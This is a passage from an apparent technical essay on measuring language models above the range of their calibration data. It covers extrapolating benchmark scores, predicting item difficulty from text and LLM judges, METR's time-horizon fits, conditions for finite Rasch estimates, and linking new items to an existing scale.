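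| Anchor Points | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| AIPW | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The regression errors are probably mostly in one direction. The MAE is about 0.80 times the RMSE when errors are normally distributed around zero, and mRMR++ has this ratio in the ordinary setting. When the source models come from the weaker half, the ratio rises to 0.93, as it would if nearly every prediction missed by a similar amount. Ridge regression pulls predictions toward the average of the models it learned from, so it most likely underestimated the strong models, as a prior centred on old models does.

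gp-IRT bears most closely on the case for a calibrated scale, because part of it fixes the item parameters from the source models and then estimates the new model's ability. It extrapolated much better than the regressions, which is some support for that case. Its RMSE is not clearly worse than the random sample's, since their confidence intervals overlap, although its Kendall correlations are. But in the ordinary setting gp-IRT had only two thirds of the random sample's error, with the same number of source models. Extrapolation wiped out this whole advantage.

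Bowyer and colleagues also held out one model family at a time on six of the benchmarks. RMSE rose from 1.90 to 1.92 for mRMR++ and from 2.33 to 2.61 for gp-IRT. Testing on an unfamiliar family therefore added only a little error for these methods, far less than testing on stronger models did.

### Why augmented inverse propensity weighting survives

Bowyer and colleagues take AIPW from *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who proposed it for this situation, where the source models don't represent the new one. They also take the processed leaderboard data from that paper, along with Search+ as a strong baseline.

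The other regressions learn from old models how a handful of answers relates to total accuracy, and they assume that this relation also holds for the new model. AIPW instead fits a regression to the new model's own answers. Each sampled question is one data point. The regression predicts whether the new model passes it from which old models passed it, so the old models serve only to describe the questions. The estimate is

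accuracy on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the sample)

where n is the number of sampled questions and N is the number in the whole benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a new model passes 80 of 100 randomly chosen ones. The regression predicts an 80% pass rate on the sample and 76% on the other 900 questions, because those questions resemble the ones the model failed. The estimated pass rate on the full benchmark is then 80 − 0.9 × 4, or 76.4%.

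The correction uses only a difference between two predictions, so if the regression were ten points too low on every question, the estimate would stay the same. If the old models' answers didn't help predict the new model's, the regression would give roughly the same prediction everywhere and the estimate would fall back to the plain average. The old models can therefore improve the estimate when they are relevant and do little harm otherwise. However, AIPW has a larger error in the ordinary setting, with an RMSE of 3.02 compared with 1.93 for mRMR++.

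However, AIPW estimates accuracy on the existing questions, which is easier than placing a model on an ability scale. If the new model passes all 100 sampled questions, the regression has only passes to learn from and predicts a pass on every question. The estimate is then 100%, the same as the plain average. That may be close to the model's accuracy on the full benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the model's ability is 5 or 9.

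The strong models in Bowyer and colleagues' experiment were also stronger than the source models, but not necessarily too strong for the question bank. When a model still fails a fair share of the questions, its accuracy can be measured from its own answers alone. The experiment therefore shows that extrapolation can fail even under fairly favourable conditions.

### How the current adaptive tests were validated

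For the two adaptive tests calibrated on leaderboard models, no published evaluation reports separate results for models stronger than the calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on six models, chosen because their training checkpoints are public: Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and K2-65B. They removed these models and their relatives from the calibration set, so none of the six was used to estimate the item parameters. But most of the 61 to 94 checkpoints per model were saved before training finished, and few are likely to be stronger than the best of the 102 finished models used for calibration.

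This design can show whether scores rise smoothly during training and predict rank on a related benchmark, which is what Fluid Benchmarking is for. For example, OLMo2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag stopped clearly improving in the last 30% of training, but its estimated ability kept rising, so the ability scale was still sensitive to progress. Neither measure shows whether a model stronger than every calibration model gets the right score.

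Apart from the Mixtral test, Li and colleagues validated ATLAS on a random split of the leaderboard models and on the split by release date described earlier. Neither split separates out models stronger than every calibration model. The split by date leaves out 844 models with no known date, and they don't report separate errors for any later models that were stronger than all the earlier ones.

The full-bank score used to evaluate ATLAS relies on the same item parameters as the adaptive score. If calibration gave the hard items the wrong difficulty or the wrong curve, both scores can be wrong in the same direction and still agree. Wang and colleagues' comparison outside the calibrated range, described earlier, has the same limitation.

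Krumdick and colleagues avoid this circularity by predicting whether a model will pass items it has not yet answered. But they split their 65 models at random rather than by strength. They also drop any item that every calibration model failed from the fit, and predict that the new model will fail it too. This works for a model of ordinary strength but is wrong whenever a stronger model can pass such an item. In a preliminary check on 16 tasks, they tried their method on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reasoning model outside their dataset, and saw no significant loss of accuracy when the model used reasoning.

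Testers could run a better test of the ability scale with existing leaderboard data. They could calibrate an item bank once on the weaker half of the models and once on all of them, align the two scales using the weaker half, and compare the strongest models' scores on each. Because the full calibration includes models close to the strongest ones, a large difference in their scores would be evidence that the scale set by the weaker half did not extend correctly to stronger models. The test still requires strong models that fail some of the items, because there would be nothing to compare if they answered every item correctly.

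## Judging difficulty without a solver

When every available model fails an item, the models' answers put no upper limit on its difficulty. A tester can instead estimate difficulty from the item's text, ratings by experts or language models, or the time humans need to solve it. Each method gives a finite number for any item, however hard. But researchers develop and check these methods on items that someone has solved, and the tester needs them for items beyond that range.

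### Amortized calibration

Ordinary calibration gives every item its own difficulty and needs answers from many models to estimate it, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, replace the separate difficulties with a single function of the text. They call this *amortized calibration*. It works as follows:

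1. A language model, Llama-3-8B, converts each question, preceded by a short description of its dataset, into an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content.
2. A linear formula turns the embedding into a difficulty, b, by taking a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are the same for every question.
3. The fitting program inserts this b into the Rasch formula and looks for the weights that make the calibration models' answers most probable.
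4. For a new question, the tester computes the embedding and applies the weights. No model has to answer it.

The weights are fitted directly to the models' answers, so the formula predicts difficulty for language models, not for people. It assumes that whatever made a text hard for the old models will also make a new text hard for a new model.

Truong and colleagues tried this on 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. Amortized calibration predicted right and wrong answers about as well as ordinary calibration, and its ability estimates agreed about as well with the models' average scores. Both measures average over a whole dataset, so large errors on a few very hard questions would barely change them. The researchers also removed questions on which all models had the same result, so the weights were never fitted to questions that every model failed, the kind that most needs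 a predicted difficulty.

They then trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it more the closer a question's predicted difficulty came to the target. In use, the model writes 64 candidates and the program keeps the best match. On test requests, the predicted difficulty of the chosen question differed from the target by 0.15 on average. The prediction itself could be wrong, so old models might still easily pass a question predicted to be at b = 6.

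As a further check, 35 models answered two banks of 1,000 questions each, generated in the style of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. For the eight models not used in calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those estimated from the original questions. This is decent evidence for the generated questions as a group, but it doesn't show that the hardest ones are as hard as requested.

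Harder items often come from a new benchmark, and there prediction from text is much weaker. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) fitted a related formula, with several abilities per model, to one set of questions at a time and used it to predict answers on ten others. They scored how well the predictions separated the questions each model passed from those it failed, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions for new questions from the same set scored well, but predictions across sets scored much closer to 0.5. These scores were 90th percentiles over models, so predictions for nine models in ten scored no higher. A formula fitted to all 22 datasets, like that of Truong and colleagues, may transfer better than one fitted to a single set.

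### Predicting difficulty for human examinees

Educational testers have tried to predict difficulty from text for decades, because testing new questions on students is slow and expensive. The difficulty of medical exam questions has proved especially hard to predict. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Ha and colleagues of 12,038 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Ha and colleagues predicted difficulty from word embeddings, 113 linguistic features and a measure of how hard each question was for an automatic question-answering system. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with difficulty.

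In a 2024 competition to predict the difficulty of 667 retired USMLE questions, the best of 43 entries had an average error of 0.299. Predicting the mean difficulty for every question gave an error of 0.311.

Examination writers follow guidelines that forbid needlessly long questions, misleading details and accidental hints to the answer. These guidelines make the questions better but remove many of the surface features that a program could use to predict their difficulty.

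Item difficulty is easier to predict on some other tests. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) cites a study by Razavi and Powers of 5,170 mathematics and reading items for American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. A language model rated each item on features that experts had helped to define, and a statistical model then predicted difficulty from the ratings. The correlation between predicted and measured difficulty reached 0.87. Some of that correlation may come from telling first-grade items from fifth-grade ones, which is easier than ranking questions within one licensing examination.

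### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge difficulty directly. In their study of judges and examinees, Xiong and colleagues asked six open models which of two medical questions examinees would find harder. Each question appeared in about 40 comparisons. A statistical model then scored each question so that the difference between two scores determined the odds that one question would be judged harder than the other, much as θ − b determines the odds of a pass in Rasch's formula.

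The best judge picked the harder question in about 64% of pairs, and in more than 80% of the pairs with the largest true difference. The researchers combined these scores with simple features of the questions and with the answers of models acting as simulated examinees. The best combinations had rank correlations of 0.447 with true difficulty on USMLE and 0.494 on PANCE, the American licensing examination for physician assistants. A single direct rating from Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, did about as well, with 0.443 and 0.488.

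Comparisons are practical for an adaptive test because a judge can place a new item on the existing scale by comparing it with items already in the bank. An item judged harder than every item in the bank goes above them all, but the comparisons don't determine how far above, just as an all-correct record doesn't determine a model's ability.

Li, Chen and colleagues (*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, 2025) tested direct difficulty ratings from 21 models and model settings on four examinations. The average rank correlation was 0.28. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.44, while the newer and generally stronger GPT-5 had 0.34. Most models' ratings bunched toward the easy end of the scale. Brant, Kühn and Pang (*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, 2026) found the same bias in ten models that rated 1,031 questions from Brazil's national secondary-school examination. The best models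 ranked the questions moderately well but systematically underestimated their difficulty.

Models can severely underestimate the difficulty of hard items. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort reading and writing questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard and 57% of them as easy. GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 43% for GPT-4.1. When asked to answer as a weak student, many of the models recognised more of the hard questions but fewer of the easy ones.

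ConvBERT, a much smaller language model, agreed best overall with the true levels after training on 1,010 of the test's own questions. Such training isn't possible above the top of a bank, where there are no items of known difficulty.

One way to try to correct the bias is to tell the judge what hard questions look like. In Xiong and colleagues' second study, this spread out the ratings but did not make their order more accurate. They gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred medical questions with their true difficulties and had it write a guide to rating them. Without the guide, none of three GPT-5.6 models placed any USMLE question above the 68th percentile of difficulty. With it, their highest ratings were between the 86th and 91st percentiles. But the rank correlation between rated and true difficulty fell for all five commercial models on both examinations, including Claude Opus 5.

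### Why predictions fail first at the top

A predictor with a modest correlation loses most of an extreme item's difficulty, even if the predictor has no bias on average. Measure difficulty, d, in standard deviations from the average item, and let x be the predictor's signal on the same kind of scale. If x correlates with d at r, the best linear prediction is

predicted difficulty = r × x

For items of true difficulty d, the signal x itself averages only r × d, assuming a linear relation. Substituting this gives

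average predicted difficulty = r² × d

With r = 0.32, an item whose difficulty is four standard deviations above the mean has an average predicted difficulty of 0.32² × 4, or about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. For the prediction to reach 4, the item's signal would have to be 12.5 standard deviations above the mean.

This shrinks item difficulties in the same way that a prior on ability shrinks abilities, and the error carries over to the models' scores. Suppose item difficulties have a standard deviation of one logit, and a tester adds many items whose true difficulty is 4 but whose predicted difficulty is 0.4. A new model that passes half of them has an ability of 4, but its estimated ability is 0.4. Adding more items of this kind doesn't reduce the error.

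The tester could stretch the predictions by dividing them by r², which makes them right on average at every difficulty. The cost is a very large random error:

| Correlation | Average prediction for an item at 4 | Random error after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (Ha and colleagues, USMLE) | 0.41 | 2.96 |
| 0.44 (Xiong and colleagues, USMLE) | 0.77 | 2.04 |
| 0.50 (Xiong and colleagues, PANCE) | 1.00 | 1.73 |
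| 0.87 (Razavi and Powers, school tests) | 3.03 | 0.57 |

With r = 0.32 and normally distributed signals, about 10% of all items would have a stretched prediction above 4, although only about 0.003% really are that difficult. Nearly all the items predicted to be extremely hard would therefore be of ordinary difficulty.

The ranking is also less accurate among the hardest items, because they differ less from one another in difficulty. If a predictor and difficulty are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.44 over all items falls to about 0.20 within the hardest tenth. The published correlations therefore overstate how well such a predictor could order the items needed to test a frontier model.

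Weak predictions can still be useful if the tester keeps track of their uncertainty. As Xiong and colleagues note in the study of judges and examinees, psychometricians have long combined such information with a small number of answers to stabilize calibration. A prediction of 0.4 with an error of nearly one standard deviation does little harm once a few models have passed or failed the item, unless the tester treats 0.4 as a calibrated value.

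### Hard for humans, easy for models

Even a perfect prediction of human difficulty might rank questions in the wrong order for a language model. Li, Chen and colleagues checked this by calibrating the questions on their models' answers. The rank correlation between the resulting difficulties and human difficulty was 0.13 on USMLE and 0.39 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admission test. On USMLE, more than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the questions in the hardest third for humans.

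A ceiling effect partly explains the low USMLE correlation. On about three quarters of the questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, so these questions hardly differed in difficulty for them. But there are also good reasons for the order of difficulty to differ between models and examinees. One PANCE question asks which condition in a woman's history rules out a copper intrauterine device. The answer is Wilson disease, in which the body accumulates copper. Examinees find this hard because courses rarely teach it and nothing else in the case points to it. A language model that read the fact in training may only need to recall it.

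Truong and colleagues hypothesize that a question is difficult for a language model to the extent that it differs from the model's training text, which fits this example. They leave testing this to future work. If they are right, a question's difficulty for a model could change when the developer adds new training data, even if the question and its difficulty for humans stay the same.

A model's difficulty ratings are also a poor guide to which questions it will fail, so asking a frontier model which items it finds hard can't replace testing it on them. Li, Chen and colleagues compared each model's ratings with its own answers. Given one question the model failed and one it passed, it had rated the failed one harder only 56% of the time on average, and 67% of the time for GPT-5.

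### Human time as difficulty

METR avoids ratings of difficulty by using the time a skilled human needs for a task. In its formula, the chance that an AI model completes a task depends on the task's human time, t:

P(pass) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the logistic function from Rasch's formula. The model's *50% time horizon*, h, is the human time of tasks that it completes half the time, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time follows from the same two numbers:

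80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The formula resembles the two-parameter model, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty, but the slope varies by AI model instead of by item. More importantly, human completion time sets the difficulty in advance. A task that no AI model has completed can therefore have a finite difficulty, if a human can do it or someone can estimate how long it would take a human. But an AI model that completed every task would still have an infinite estimated horizon.

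The current suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR estimates that 31 of them take a human eight hours or more, but has measured human times for only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. Each AI model usually attempts each task eight times. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that no family dominates the fit.

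In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much the results depend on fitting choices. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was then the longest METR had measured. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, so β is roughly 0.6. With these values, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 completes a 30-hour task about 37% of the time. Even the longest tasks in the suite therefore leave the lower third of the curve unobserved, and the fit relies on the assumed shape there.

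### The slope penalty

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. METR later concluded that the penalty was a mistake.

For a strong model, a shallower curve of success rate against task length gives a longer 50% horizon, because the success rate falls from 80% to 50% over a wider range of task lengths. Suppose a model's results fix its success rate at 80% for 70-minute tasks. A slope of 0.59 then puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, while a slope of 0.55 puts it at about 14.5 hours. For the strongest models, there are few tasks between the 80% and 50% points to correct the curve.

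Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' horizons less. The penalty had instead lowered the 50% horizons of weak models.

### The shape of the curve at the easy end

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. A few such failures can flatten the whole fitted curve, because a confident wrong prediction greatly lowers the likelihood. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

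METR then tried other curves. One imposed the same slope on all AI models, another capped the success rate at 99.5%, and others had thicker tails or no fixed formula. Across the reasonable choices, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The horizons of other models generally varied less because more of the tasks were near their level.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The common slope predicted best, while the standard logistic curve and several others did about equally well. As with the item response formulas, the comparison doesn't show which curve to trust beyond the available tasks.

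### Which tasks, and how long they really take

A handful of tasks can change the estimate as much as the choice of curve can. About 15% of the suite is public. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changed the horizon of most other models by no more than 5 to 10%.

The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. Its success rate on one of them was 100%, compared with 0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimization tasks.

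The task lengths are also uncertain. METR compared repeated human attempts at the same task and found that about 80% were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. It also checked expert judgement directly by comparing researchers' estimates with times that humans later recorded. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of those times.

This noise makes the tasks with the longest listed times look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. Suppose the true lengths have a median of one hour and their natural logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. With the noise METR found in estimates, a task listed at 20 hours would typically take about 7.5 hours. An AI model that completes such tasks then gets credit for more human time than they require.

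METR uses noisy task lengths without adjusting them, which exaggerates the extremes and makes a strong model look stronger. A predictor fitted to text makes a strong model look weaker instead, because it pulls hard items toward the average.

METR tried two corrections. The simpler one treats every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. The second, SIMEX, adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to lengths without noise. It lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% with the standard curve but by 6% with the common slope.

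| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Standard curve, with success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Common slope, corrected for noise | 7 h 51 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

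The noise correction is an extrapolation, and METR warns against relying on its exact values. Adding as much noise as the data probably already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

METR says that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within its published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. When it expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

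### What human time assumes

The time-horizon formula assumes that tasks which take humans longer are harder for AI models, and that each doubling of human time lowers a given model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Both assumptions are plausible on average for software tasks, since a longer task usually has more steps and more opportunities to fail. But two tasks that take humans equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for that difficulty.

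The scale also depends on which humans METR times and how it summarizes their results. A METR post by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors discusses these choices. METR timed skilled professionals, but top engineers would be faster, so timing them instead would shorten every listed time. METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting a failure after eight hours as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would lengthen the listed times. METR also averages successful times with the geometric mean, and the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher.

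These conventions matter less for comparisons between AI models if METR applies them consistently. A bigger problem is that tasks that take humans equally long can be much harder for models in one field than in another. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer through its visual interface, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. A bank that mixed these tasks with programming tasks therefore could not use human time as a common measure of difficulty.

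Even within programming, human effort doesn't always predict a model's success. OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, although the price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. The METR author still doesn't know why.

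## Calibrating new items that no earlier model can solve

An item's difficulty can be predicted from its text or from how long people take to solve it, but the prediction remains unconfirmed until some model passes the item. The first passes come when a new model solves part of a hard set. They show how hard the items are for that model, but not necessarily how much harder they are than the items in the old bank. Without knowing that, the tester can't place the new items on the existing scale.

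### When Rasch estimates are finite

If every calibration model failed an item, the item's difficulty b has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as b increases. When a new model of ability θ passes the item, the likelihood is multiplied by the probability of that pass, σ(θ − b), which falls toward zero as b increases. The likelihood then peaks at a finite b, but the tester needs to know θ to find that peak. If the new model also passed all the old items, θ has no finite estimate either, and the likelihood keeps rising as θ and b increase together.

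The general condition comes from the statistics of tournaments. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that one player beats another as e^s / (e^s + e^t), where s and t are the players' strengths. Rasch's formula, P(pass) = e^θ / (e^θ + e^b), has the same form, so each answer is like a match between a model of strength θ and an item of strength b. The model wins if it passes, and otherwise the item wins.

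Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and L. R. Ford Jr. in 1957 proved when the strengths in such a tournament have finite estimates that are unique apart from the choice of zero. For every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. Gerhard Fischer published the corresponding condition for the Rasch model in 1981. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) applies it to exams by treating students and questions as points and each answer as an arrow between a student and a question. The estimates are finite exactly when a path along the arrows leads from every point to every other.

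An item that every model failed breaks this condition because it is a group of one that has never lost. A model that answered every item correctly breaks it for the same reason.

Gaps in the table are not the main obstacle. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, estimates very probably exist even if most answers are missing at random, as long as the share present is somewhat above the minimum needed to connect all models and items. But a connected table doesn't guarantee finite estimates, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out for the Bradley–Terry model. Whether they exist also depends on which answers are correct, so a tester can check Ford's condition only after collecting the answers.

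### Two groups with an unknown distance between them

Take two old models, two new models, two old items (A and B) and two new items (X and Y):

| | Item A | Item B | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Old model 2 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| New model 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| New model 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass |

No model passed every item, and every item has both passes and failures. The estimates are still infinite, because the new models passed every old item and the old models failed every new one.

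Within each group, models and items are evenly matched. Put the old group at 0 and the new group at g. The eight answers within the groups each have a probability of 1/2, whatever g is. The eight answers between the groups each have a probability of σ(g), so the likelihood of the whole table is

(1/2)⁸ × σ(g)⁸

This increases with g and never reaches a maximum. The same happens in any table that splits this way, because adding the same constant to every new model's ability and every new item's difficulty leaves the differences within the new group unchanged and makes every answer between the groups more probable. *ChoiceRank* (2016) uses a similar division into two groups to prove the condition for a related model of how people choose among links in a network.

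The table gives a lower bound on the gap g between the groups. If we treat the positions within each group as known, setting σ(g)⁸ = 0.05 gives g = 0.79, so we can say with 95% confidence that the groups are at least 0.79 logits apart. The table gives no upper bound, for the same reason that an all-correct record gives none.

One answer in the opposite direction makes the estimate of the gap g finite. If old model 1 had passed item X, or new model 1 had failed item A instead, seven of the eight answers between the groups would favour the new group. With all models and items within a group still at the same level, the likelihood σ(g)⁷(1 − σ(g)) peaks at g = ln 7, or 1.95. The standard error is about 1.1 logits, so the estimate is still imprecise.

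A fifth model of intermediate strength can also connect the groups. Suppose it passes A and X but fails B and Y. The most probable distance between the groups is then 2.57 logits, with the fifth model halfway between them. To connect the groups, the model must fail an old item and pass a new one. If it passed every old item, it would join the new group, and if it failed every new item, it would join the old one.

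With more items, a model of intermediate ability gives a usable measurement. If the old items have difficulty b = 2, the new ones have b = 6, and the model has ability θ = 4, it should fail about 12% of the old items and pass about 12% of the new ones. Fifty items of each kind then give an estimate of the distance between the two sets with a standard error of about 0.6 logits. This is a reason to test models released between the calibration models and the newest one, even if nobody needs their scores.

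Until some answers link the new items to the old scale, the tester can keep the new items on a separate scale with its own zero. The tester can use it to compare new models that pass some of the new items and fail others, but not to measure how far those models are from the old ones.

### Common models and fixed anchors

Testers usually put two sets of items on a common scale by having the same models answer both. In ATLAS, Li and colleagues divided HellaSwag into 50 parts because fitting the three-parameter item response model to all the items at once would take a lot of computation. Every calibration model had answered every part, so the separately fitted parts shared a common scale.

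If the item bank keeps growing, the tester also has to keep the old part of the scale fixed each time items are added. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) does this with anchor items. The researchers calibrate an initial benchmark on a set of reference models, group similar items and choose one item from each group as an anchor. When a new benchmark arrives, they estimate its item parameters while holding all earlier anchor parameters fixed. Refitting all the parameters would change the scale, so last year's ability estimates would no longer be comparable with this year's.

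Habba and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks with 395 models, and on 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models, adding one benchmark or subject at a time. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the method predicted a model's full accuracy to within 2 to 3 percentage points. On the six benchmarks, its predicted ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking. A complete refit had the same correlation, and random samples of the same size had 0.91. The prediction error stayed stable as the chain of benchmarks grew.

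The method needs a fairly large set of reference models. On the six benchmarks, results were unstable with 25 models and reliable with about 100. Using the items with the highest discrimination as anchors led to much larger errors, because those items came from a narrow part of the range.

Fixing the anchors preserves the existing scale, but it can't supply the overlap that is missing when the reference models fail every new item or a new model passes every anchor. Habba and colleagues' experiments extend the scale to more benchmarks, not to stronger models.

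### Online calibration

Testing companies calibrate new questions by slipping them into ordinary adaptive tests. The simplest procedure is Method A, which Martha Stocking introduced in 1988:

1. Each examinee takes an adaptive test of calibrated items, with a few new items mixed in that don't count toward the score.
2. The program estimates the examinee's ability from the calibrated items alone, by maximum likelihood.
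3. It treats these abilities as exact and fits a separate logistic curve to the answers on each new item.

Errors in the ability estimates distort the fitted curves. Suppose true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. An item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2 would then appear to have a discrimination of about 0.77 and a difficulty of about 2.5. The examinees with the highest estimates were partly lucky, so they pass the new item less often than their estimates predict, and the fitted curve is too flat.

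Stocking's Method B adds a correction for such distortions. Examinees also answer some anchor items whose parameters are established. The program recalibrates these anchors along with the new items, finds the shift and stretch that bring the anchors back to their established values, and applies the same shift and stretch to the new items. This works if the new items are distorted in the same way as the anchors. Anchors that a new model always passes can't reveal an error in that model's estimated ability, so Method B does little to correct distortions at the top of the scale.

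Other methods replace the single ability estimate with a distribution. In 1990, Howard Wainer and Robert Mislevy introduced a method with one cycle of the EM algorithm, which alternates between working out the likely abilities and re-estimating the items. For each examinee, the program computes the posterior of ability from the calibrated items. It then chooses the new item's parameters to maximize

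∏ᵢ ∫ P(answer of examinee i | θ, new item) × p(θ | calibrated answers of i) dθ

The integral averages over the abilities examinee i might plausibly have, so the fit accounts for the uncertainty. The multiple-cycle version, which Ban and colleagues introduced in 2001, repeats the process. From the second cycle on, the posterior also uses the answers to the new items. These answers can improve the ability estimates, but a faulty new item can now distort them.

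*Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (Jewsbury and Nydick, 2026) proposes a way to account for uncertain abilities with less computation, aimed at item banks such as that of the Duolingo English Test. The method draws several plausible abilities for each examinee, using only the calibrated items, and fits an ordinary logistic regression for each new item. The random draws flatten the fitted curve, much as estimation error does in Method A. The amount of flattening depends on how uncertain the abilities are compared with how much they vary among the examinees who took the item, so a formula can correct it.

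In simulations with the two-parameter model, this correction removed much of the bias, including when an adaptive program chose which new items each test-taker received. The confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, or more often. But the formula assumes that the posterior of ability is normal and about equally wide for every test-taker. An AI model that has answered every item correctly violates both assumptions, because its posterior is much wider than the others and may have a long upper tail.

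Jewsbury and Nydick also address the case in which ability perfectly separates passes from failures, so the item's curve has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. This happens when all the old models fail a new item and a much stronger new model passes it. If the strongest old model has an ability of 2.5 and the new one has an ability of 6, an infinitely steep curve at any difficulty between 2.5 and 6 fits perfectly. They recommend Firth's penalized likelihood, which gives a finite estimate by applying the Jeffreys prior, the weight used in Warm's method. The estimate depends on this prior as well as the answers, as Warm's estimate does for an all-correct record.

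### From a shrunken score to an item's difficulty

The model at θ = 6 received a score of 2.90 from ten passes at b = 2 and a standard normal prior. Suppose it then passes a new item in 20 of 40 attempts. The item's true difficulty is 6, but a tester who treats 2.90 as the model's ability will record b = 2.90, the difficulty at which a model at 2.90 passes half the time.

Calibrating new items this way makes every difficulty estimate 3.1 logits too low. The differences between the estimates are still correct, so the error can't be detected from the new model's answers to these items. Testing more items doesn't help, because their estimates all depend on the same score and so have the same error.

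The error then affects later models. A successor at θ = 8 passes 88% of the new items, and a long test made up of those items would place it at 4.90. Its estimated lead over the first new model is correct, but its estimated lead over the average old model is 4.90 instead of 8.

If each new generation passes everything in the bank and the tester keeps the same prior, the compression gets worse. Suppose each generation is four logits stronger than the last. Each model passes all ten of the newest items, and the tester uses its score to calibrate ten harder items that it passes half the time:

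| Generation | True ability | Difficulty recorded for the ten items it passes | Score | Difficulty recorded for the next ten items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2.00 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Second | 10 | 2.90 | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| Third | 14 | 3.51 | 3.94 | 3.94 |

The true gain is four logits each time, but the recorded gains are 0.61 and 0.43. Steady progress therefore appears slow and seems to be slowing down.

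Integrating over the posterior, as the one-cycle EM method does, helps little. The first model's posterior has a mean of 2.94 and very little probability near 6, so nearly all the abilities the method averages over are far too low.

Testing the old models on the new item as well can reveal the error. If the item's difficulty were 2.90, seven or eight of 100 old models with a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 should pass it, and the chance that all 100 fail would be about 4 in 10,000. At the true difficulty of 6, that chance is about 67%.

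Adding these failures to the fit is not enough. If the new model's ability stays fixed at 2.90, its 20 passes in 40 attempts and the old models' 100 failures give the item a difficulty of about 3.4. The tester also has to let the new model's ability change, or leave its answers out when calibrating the item.

### Where overlap can come from

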